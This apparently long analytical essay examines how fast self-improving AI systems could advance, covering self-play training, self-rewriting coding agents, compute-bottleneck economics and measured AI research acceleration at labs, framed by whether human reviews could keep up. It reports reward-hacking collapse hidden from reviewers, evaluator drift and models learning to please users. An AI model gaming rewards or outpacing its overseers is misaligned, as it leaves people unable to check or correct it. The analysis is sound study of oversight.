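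Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight coding model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The mathematics score rose most, from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had trained only on programs. The best earlier model of that size had scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 human-selected problems. However, that model started from a general model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8% from the same starting point. Self-made problems therefore came close to matching human-selected ones but did not clearly beat them.

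Larger models gained more. The model with 3 billion weights improved by 5.7 points, the one with 7 billion by 10.2 and the one with 14 billion by 13.2. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the other two kept improving. These results give some support to the premise that more capable systems learn better, but they come from three models in one family. The training seems to have caused little forgetting. The general model's score on one coding benchmark fell from 73.2% to 71.3%, while its average coding score rose by 3.2 points.

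It is less clear how much the model gained from learning to choose its problems. Its score rose from 39.8% to 46.8% when the researchers trained it both to set problems and to solve them. When they trained it only to solve problems, and prompted it to set them, it reached 45.4%. Training the problem-setter therefore accounted for about a fifth of the gain, and most of the rest came from practice with a reliable checker. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) found a larger effect in models that search for information. With a frozen problem-setter, the gains were limited, and scores fell on some questions that required several steps. That system checks its questions with simple language software, so poor questions may accumulate unless the problem-setter learns to avoid them.

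*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the method to longer tasks. The problem-setter works through a task in a software environment and saves the state after each subtask. The solver then starts from the same initial state, and software compares its results with the saved states. The two models take turns training, so the problem-setter has to find longer sequences as the solver improves. People still build the environment and the software that compares the results.

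### What tells the system that it is right

In Absolute Zero, the code runner both rejects faulty problems and marks the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these jobs in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to predict the output of programs it had written. A filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In some runs, the reward depended on the true output. In others, the model answered each problem 16 times and received a higher reward the more its answers agreed, whether or not they were right.

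The model started at about 14% accuracy. With the filter, it reached 71% with rewards based on true outputs and 67% with rewards based only on agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward. Models rewarded for agreement learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time. Giving their problem-setter access to the true outputs only made this happen sooner, because clean, simple problems were the easiest to agree on. Rewards based on true outputs failed because the model filled its training pool with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was often no single right answer to learn.

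The researchers then let a share of the faulty programs through, with agreement as the reward:

| Share of faulty programs admitted | Accuracy late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

Because the drop was sudden, a system could look healthy to reviewers until shortly before it failed. At 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44, although test scores had barely moved. At 40%, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, even though the model could no longer do the task it was practising. Reviewers would therefore need the training records, and a single overall score could mislead them.

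Programs and formal proofs are unusually easy to check, but for other subjects developers have to find a substitute for such checks. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several. Agent0 treats the majority answer as correct, SPICE takes questions and answers from documents, and R-Few uses examples that people have labelled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Multi-Agent Evolve, in which the same underlying model answers open-ended questions and judges the answers. Such a judge can share the solver's mistakes. If it also learns from answers it approved earlier, its blind spots may grow, a problem that *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluator drift.

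The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that training models on problems they set themselves works "remarkably well" where a program can verify the answers. Much of AI research can also be scored automatically, so self-directed training could work there too. Deciding what is worth improving, one of the obstacles Yang named, is much harder to score.

### Whether self-made problems run out

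A model with a code runner can learn something new from programs it wrote itself. It can't reliably predict what a complicated program will output, so running the program gives it new information, just as the answer to each question about the cut-off does. The common objection that a model can't learn anything new from material it wrote itself is therefore too strong in this case.

In practice, though, useful problems have often run out. Even in the stable runs with a perfect filter, Pu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the proposed problems eventually entered the training pool. The model learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old problems, and then stopped improving. Loosening the filter didn't help because there were too few valid problems at the right difficulty.

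Other researchers report the same pattern. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) notes that most such systems level off early and problem-setters tend to drift towards trivial or unsolvable problems. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the variety of problems stagnated early in training. Standard measures of word variety did not detect this, because a model can change the wording while asking essentially the same thing.

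The best evidence that a system can get past the plateau comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave the model a third role as a guide, which scores each new problem. Problems score well if they are relevant to a target theorem the model hasn't yet proved and aren't needlessly messy. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies the solutions. In fewer than 80 rounds, the model passed the level where the researchers' best ordinary reinforcement learning method was expected to flatten out. After 200 rounds, the model, which has 7 billion weights, had solved more problems than one with 671 billion. However, the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had practised for those targets for 200 rounds.

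*CompassPlay* (2026) steers the problem-setter more explicitly. For each proposed problem, it calculates the gradient that training on the problem would produce and compares it with the gradient from a reference set. In the coding experiments, this set consists of outside problems with known solutions. The more closely the two gradients align, the higher the reward. The method can therefore select problems that should help with the reference set without first training on each one.

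Both methods work by tying the model's problems to targets that people supply. They show that a model can avoid a plateau, but not that it can keep finding worthwhile problems without outside direction. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems. A continual learner in everyday use would get these from its users, so it might be less likely to run out of useful problems than a model in an isolated experiment. But users' requests rarely come with an exact way to check the result.

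### Rewriting the program around a frozen model

A system can also improve without training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that combined a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with a Python program that let it run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite the program but not the model. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, whereas the Darwin version makes the change and then tests it.

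In each of 80 iterations, software picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the records of its own attempts, proposes a feature and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts 10 programming tasks, and up to 190 more if it does well. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring versions proved useful, because the best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance.

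The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the discoveries were ordinary good practice, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and asking a model to pick the best. The discoveries also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one scored 59.5%.

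In a control experiment, the original agent made every edit, so improvements in coding couldn't make the editor better. The gains in this experiment tapered off quickly. This is some of the most direct evidence that one improvement can help to find the next, which none of the optimiser experiments tested. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which gives an idea of how small C could be. But the researchers had deliberately started with a bare program that was easy to improve, and the frozen model limited how much the agent could improve. Because the model's weights never changed, they couldn't lose earlier skills, and the archive preserved every earlier agent that still worked. People had set the tests, the way the software chose parents and the rules of the archive in advance.

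Its 2026 successor can also rewrite the part that proposes improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability made little difference in coding, although the system's score on the Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The ability helped more in predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and in designing the rewards that train a simulated robot.

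| System | Accuracy on paper decisions | Score on robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the improver held fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The differences between the last two systems could be due to chance. The starting score of zero on paper decisions is also misleading, because the agent's answers were in the wrong format and were marked zero regardless of their content.

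The researchers then applied improvers that had developed on these two tasks to a third, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the transferred improvers produced much better markers, while the original improver made almost no progress. So the system had learned something about how to improve agents that carried over to a new subject. However, the starting agent again scored zero because of its format, and part of what carried over may have been how to fix that. The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

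### When weight updates beat stored notes

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores what it learns as code, which people can read and undo, rather than in its model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared the two approaches in several settings beyond the three-subject test, and found that whether a model needed to change its weights depended on what it had to learn.

Notes did best when the new knowledge was easy to write down as a fact. On the changed Wikipedia facts, a method that rewrote the model's instructions scored highest, though its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. One method that trained the weights fell further on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. This drop disappeared when the researchers removed trivial edits from the data and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. With those changes, most methods learned hardly any of the new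 facts, but two that trained the weights by reward or preference scored about 0.22 on them, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

Weight updates looked better when the useful pattern was weak and spread over many examples. The model read companies' annual reports, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the following 30 days. One method produced notes that turned into generic financial advice, and its predictions for later years got worse. A method that trained the weights while staying close to the model's earlier answers raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to about 62%. Each year had only 50 test reports, so chance could account for much of that gain. A reinforcement learning method, which is sensitive to noisy rewards, got worse even though it also trained the weights.

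Training a model's weights had its clearest advantage in multi-step tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A model with 32 billion weights that kept notes on its earlier attempts completed 46.5% of three-step tasks, up from 32.4% without notes. A model with 8 billion weights completed none before training. After training on successful attempts by a stronger model, it completed 40% of three-step tasks and 6.7% of ten-step tasks, and it beat the larger model on single steps. The comparison is uneven because the models differed in size and only the smaller one learned from a stronger teacher. Still, it fits Patel's saxophone example. If the same is true of larger models, a system that directs its own learning would have to change its weights to gain new skills.

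## Estimates of how far compute and training time limit self-improvement

A system that gains skills by changing its weights needs compute for every change. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating the gradient takes about four more.

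A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights, on hardware that delivers 4 × 10^17 operations a second, illustrates how widely the compute needed varies.

| Training material | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A million tokens of experience from each of 1,000 copies | 10^9 | 25 minutes |
| The same, mixed with nine times as much old material to prevent forgetting | 10^10 | 4.2 hours |
| A complete pretraining run | 10^13 | 174 days |

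Small updates therefore take little time. A system that made one every 25 minutes would change its weights about 3,500 times during a 60-day review, although it might take many such updates to change what the model can do. If the system chose its material by trying 100 versions of a billion-token lesson and keeping the one that works best, each update would take almost two days instead of 25 minutes.

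Testing a new learning rule at full scale takes another 174 days. A trial with a thousandth of the compute takes about four hours, so a self-improving system could improve quickly if small trials reliably predicted the results of large ones. Henry Josephson's guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls whether they do so a crux of the debate about rapid software progress.

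### Whether more thinking can replace more compute

AI research needs both ideas and experiments. If AI systems supplied unlimited ideas, experiments might hold them back. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a formula that combines two inputs, here with equal weight:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is research labour, human or AI. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. K and L both start at 1, so Y does too.

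Suppose automation multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. If ρ is −1, Y is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98. Even infinitely many researchers would only remove the second term, so progress can at most double in speed. If ρ is −0.25, Y is (0.5 + 0.158)^(−4), or about 5.3, and the ceiling is 16 times the original speed. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1.

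| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 250,500 | None |

A low limit on the speed of self-improvement would rule out an explosion, but changes could still come faster than humans can review them. Suppose a significant change now takes six months. At 1.98 times the speed, it would take about 91 days, just longer than a 60- to 90-day review. At 5.3 times the speed, it would take 34 days, and reviewers would fall behind.

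The ceiling also rises when companies buy more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If research compute grew as fast, after one year progress could be up to 6.4 times as fast as at the start, with ρ at −1.

### Davidson's replies

Researchers at Epoch AI used a ρ of about −0.4, taken from American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 6. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) replies in detail. Davidson accepts that compute bottlenecks are the best objection to a software explosion, but doubts that estimates from other industries, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, apply to AI research.

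Those estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital changed by roughly a factor of two, whereas automation might change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Estimates of ρ also move closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

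Davidson also argues that compute isn't quite the right input to hold fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these still need as much compute as before. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit. But the supply of chips and the number of researchers both grew greatly over the same period, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when only labour grows.

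Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds a ceiling below about 30 implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He expects compute to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, however, it appears to matter sooner, since 1,000 times the labour makes progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. Overall, he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%.

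### One set of data, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ inside AI companies. It uses 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by spending a larger share of its budget on compute. The companies did, and Whitfill and Wu's first calculation gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. A σ that high would mean there is no ceiling, and labour alone could in principle drive an explosion.

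The second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

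If σ is above 1, the familiar threshold at r = 1 applies. If it is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves (a negative β in the growth equation). Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a human team of fixed size would then be enough to cause an explosion.

We can't tell from the data which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute in every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The ratio of research to training compute doesn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but nobody has shown that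 it did. The assumption especially weakens the second calculation, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

### Newer estimates

Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. These fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 if ρ is 0 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, because the return on labour is then cut to a third of its value. So limited compute could prevent acceleration even without a hard ceiling.

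Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, identifies two errors in some earlier analyses. These analyses underestimated how fast software improves, which made an explosion look too unlikely, and ignored improvements that work better at larger scale, which made an explosion look too likely if compute stays fixed.

In the most recent calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point made them about 9% faster. To reach the 15% threshold, they would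 have had to work more than nine times as fast.

That comparison probably overstates AI's effect, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because faster engineering doesn't speed up all of research. But 9% is an average over the period, and the most recent points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun but could begin soon. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree that productivity gains are approaching the threshold, but call the evidence on compute mixed. Based on the limited data available, they think software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments must grow that much, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

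Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure how far compute limits their research by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Small experiments would be a good guide to large ones if algorithmic improvements saved the same share of compute at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used a model that assumes this, and estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It also estimated that improvements whose benefits grow with scale contributed very little.

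In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They removed innovations one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations had saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the standard language-model design before the transformer, but the innovations overlapped and the actual advantage was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for changes the researchers hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to only about 76-fold.

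Comparing the designs at different scales revealed most of the missing gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute levels gives even an early version of the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between larger networks and more text, multiplies that by 3.7, and all the improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

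The figure of 352 is an extrapolation over a huge range, since the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million weights. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023, before most of the work on reasoning models.

If the finding holds, software may not keep improving at its historical rate when a system's supply of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With compute at 1,000, raising algorithm quality from 100 to 1,000 makes the system ten times as able, but raising it further has no effect without more chips.

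Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects most objections of this kind, but not this one. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, r is half as large as it seemed, so an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.6. According to the article, this could "very plausibly block" a software explosion.

But a fixed compute budget can still be very large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when improvements depend on scale, they may yield much larger gains at a large fixed budget than at a small one. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, its first users could have had the whole 352-fold gain almost at once. Dependence on scale therefore makes steady improvement at fixed compute less likely, but allows a new kind of learner to cause a larger jump.

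In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses similar evidence to argue that a new algorithm would make the old trend irrelevant. He cites a 2020 comparison in which LSTMs and transformers follow different curves relating compute to performance. Gundlach and colleagues don't share his forecast, but they find that progress came mostly from rare changes in design, not from many small refinements. They also show that the measured rate depends heavily on the baseline. One series of increasingly large transformers improves by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all when it is an ordinary transformer.

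A better algorithm could also be hard to recognise, because one that would be much better at full scale might look only slightly better, or even worse, in a small experiment. A self-improving system would then need large trials to find it, since the results of the four-hour tests would be misleading. This wouldn't slow the search for a learner like the one Byrnes expects, whose advantage would be clear with very little compute.

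### Long runs and slow feedback

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Developers can divide the work of one step among more chips, but only up to a limit. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who found no direct evidence on how much this would slow a self-improvement loop.

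Davidson roughly estimates the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimate assumes that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can achieve this with one more doubling of efficiency, which lets it train an equally capable model on half the compute. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%.

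This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for some time. Davidson also considers a company that automates its research suddenly, when a training run still takes 100 days. In one such case, the model reaches infinite ability after about 5 months if each discovery takes effect immediately, and after about 16 months if the company has to train the discoveries into the system. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, the 16 months drops to 10.

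The slower version is close to continual learning on a very large scale, because the company keeps training the same system rather than starting again. Progress is still slow at first. Total effective training grows by only about 60% in the first 60 days, because new training takes time to outweigh the original 100 days. If a significant change means a doubling, a 60-day review could keep up at that stage. Some improvements, such as better tools or software that runs the model more efficiently, avoid this delay.

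Feedback from the world causes a different kind of delay, which running more copies doesn't shorten. Suppose a system learns from month-long projects that each get a single mark at the end. A thousand copies produce a thousand marks a month, but the first marks still take a month to arrive. For skills learned this way, C can't fall much below a month unless the system finds earlier signs of success. In AI research, by contrast, a system can often test a change and see the result quickly. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive.

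AI may also improve only part of the training process. Suppose two necessary parts each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%, making the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that part can't make the whole process more than twice as efficient, because the other part still uses as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that fade when a part AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

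### Scarce rewards and the limits of a test

Language models have learned mostly from human text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies now pay experts for demonstrations and build exercises from existing software. Forethought's article on data uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can supply this way. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist.

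The same article describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. An AI system that invented a replacement would have no such material to learn from, and might be worse at research on its own invention than on the transformer. It could write the material itself, but that would take compute.

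Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion by less than a factor of two, because they lengthen each step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each is still half as long as the one before. The conclusion depends on that proportion staying constant. If better systems were harder to teach and check, so that the three steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 9 months and the acceleration would disappear.

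AI researcher Quintin Pope published a critique of Yudkowsky's views in 2023, and in the debate that followed, people disputed whether training loss itself limits self-improvement. One critic of Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that designs other AI systems and scores them on a large set of automatically marked tasks. The critic expected it to improve until it had nothing left to gain on those tasks, and to stop at a "low superintelligence" because people wrote them. The critic also expected shortages of computing hardware and robots to limit it.

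The one-weight model reaches such a limit once it fits its only example, but someone can give it another. A defender of Yudkowsky's position replied that human engineers deal with this problem by adding harder tasks, so an AI system with their abilities could do the same. The defender also pointed to grokking, in which networks get better at new problems long after they have stopped making errors on their training examples.

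Both sides agreed that improvement would stop somewhere but disagreed about how far away the limit is. The experiments in which models set their own problems give each side some support, since the models wrote useful exercises but mostly ran out of good ones. Models can therefore keep improving after their loss is low, but only with a source of harder problems and a way to check the answers.

### A learner that needs far less data

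If someone discovered a learning algorithm that needs a thousandth of the data, learning everything a model learned in the 174-day pretraining run would take 10^10 tokens instead of 10^13. How long this would take depends on how much computation the algorithm does for each token.

| Operations per token, compared with ordinary training | Time to complete the training |
|---|---|
| The same | 4.2 hours |
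| 100 times as many | 17 days |
| 1,000 times as many | 174 days |

A system that needs less data to learn won't necessarily need less time. It could learn more from each example by going over it repeatedly, imagining variations or comparing it with what it already knows, but all of this takes compute.

Byrnes and another writer disagreed about whether compute limits how quickly AI can learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 30 hours, while self-driving companies use enormous amounts of data. The comparison is unfair because the teenager has already spent years learning about the world. Byrnes replied that no existing algorithm could match the teenager even if it first had 18 years of virtual experience and videos, and denied that a shortage of compute was the reason. The other writer thought human-like learning would need more compute of some kind, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger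 version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of a current Tesla's computer.

If Byrnes is right, the economic objection is much weaker. If a full training run took four hours, a company could do about 1,000 in the time one takes now. In the formula, this is like raising K from 1 to 1,000. With 100 times the labour and ρ at −1, progress would be about 182 times as fast, compared with 1.98 times before, and a lack of researchers would limit it more than a lack of compute. A company might instead use the saved compute to train much larger models, as companies have often done with earlier gains. Its training runs would then grow longer again, though its models would be more capable.

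Slow feedback would still hold such a learner back, but less than it holds back current models. It might learn a skill from ten projects where a current model needs ten thousand, but each project would take as long as before. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. For a job that only one person does, the system would have to follow that person at human speed.

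Forethought expects AI systems doing research to discover this kind of learner during a software explosion, so the explosion would have to start without it. Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar route, in which a system that is good only at narrow optimisation finds an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its weights while in use. Current bottlenecks could delay that discovery even if they did little to slow the learner afterwards. If people found the algorithm first, as Byrnes expects, the delay would depend on human research.

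These estimates can't establish how fast an AI system that keeps learning would improve. Whitfill and Wu measured how four companies divided their spending between staff and chips, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how efficiently different designs learn from text. Neither study included a system that learned from its own work after release, so neither measured the most important quantity for this question, the compute needed for each lasting new skill.

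These estimates also concern research that produces better learning systems, and a continual learner can change significantly without such research. A shortage of compute for large experiments might keep its successor months away, but the learner could still update every 25 minutes. C would then depend on how quickly it could find good material and check what it had learned.

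## The pace observed at AI companies and the forecasts drawn from it

AI companies already use their models to help develop better ones. So far, each successor is a separate model that people train, test and freeze. Observing this process can show how quickly one generation follows another, but not how quickly a single system would change if it retrained itself.

### How much of the work AI does

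Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

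Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it rewrite a small training program to run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these speed-ups don't carry over to real training runs.

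Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

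A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done instead. The judge, another Claude model that could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. The models did worse on 127 moments at which the human had chosen well, where the judge rated their suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

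OpenAI has published similar figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, and agents may achieve much less in an hour than a person does. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decide which results to pursue and which systems to release.

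Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies regularly publish the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its own AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

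Anthropic has observed that Claude now produces code faster than engineers can check it, so human code review has become a bottleneck. In response, the company has Claude review every proposed change too. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities is much harder than reviewing code, so overseers would probably face a worse bottleneck.

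### A product that retrains from live use

The closest thing to continual learning in a widely used product comes from coding tools. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor's engineers wrote in September 2025 that they were releasing new versions of Tab several times a day, each trained on how users had responded to the one before. Releasing a version and collecting enough responses for the next update took them an hour and a half to two hours.

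The training signal is simple. In the engineers' example, the model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

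At three versions a day, 180 versions would appear during a 60-day review. Nobody could study each one for weeks, but each differs only slightly from the last, and the model does one narrow job. The time the model takes to change significantly (C) is therefore much longer than the time between updates. Cursor's engineers chose the reward and the learning rule, and the model influenced its training data only through the suggestions it made.

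Retraining a frontier model this way would raise harder questions. It is clear within seconds whether a user accepts an edit, but the value of a research idea may take months to emerge. A general model could also learn to please its users in ways its developers never intended, and this would look like success if measured by acceptance rate.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to the pace of progress, because the work left to people may slow the rest. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the pace itself. Over 11 weeks, its researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined employee surveys, compute and staffing figures, and benchmark results for released and unreleased models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined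 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

A significant change that used to take six months would take about 140 days at 1.3 times the pace, 91 at twice the pace and 61 at three times. If reviews take 60 to 90 days, METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether reviewers would keep up comfortably, barely keep up or fall behind.

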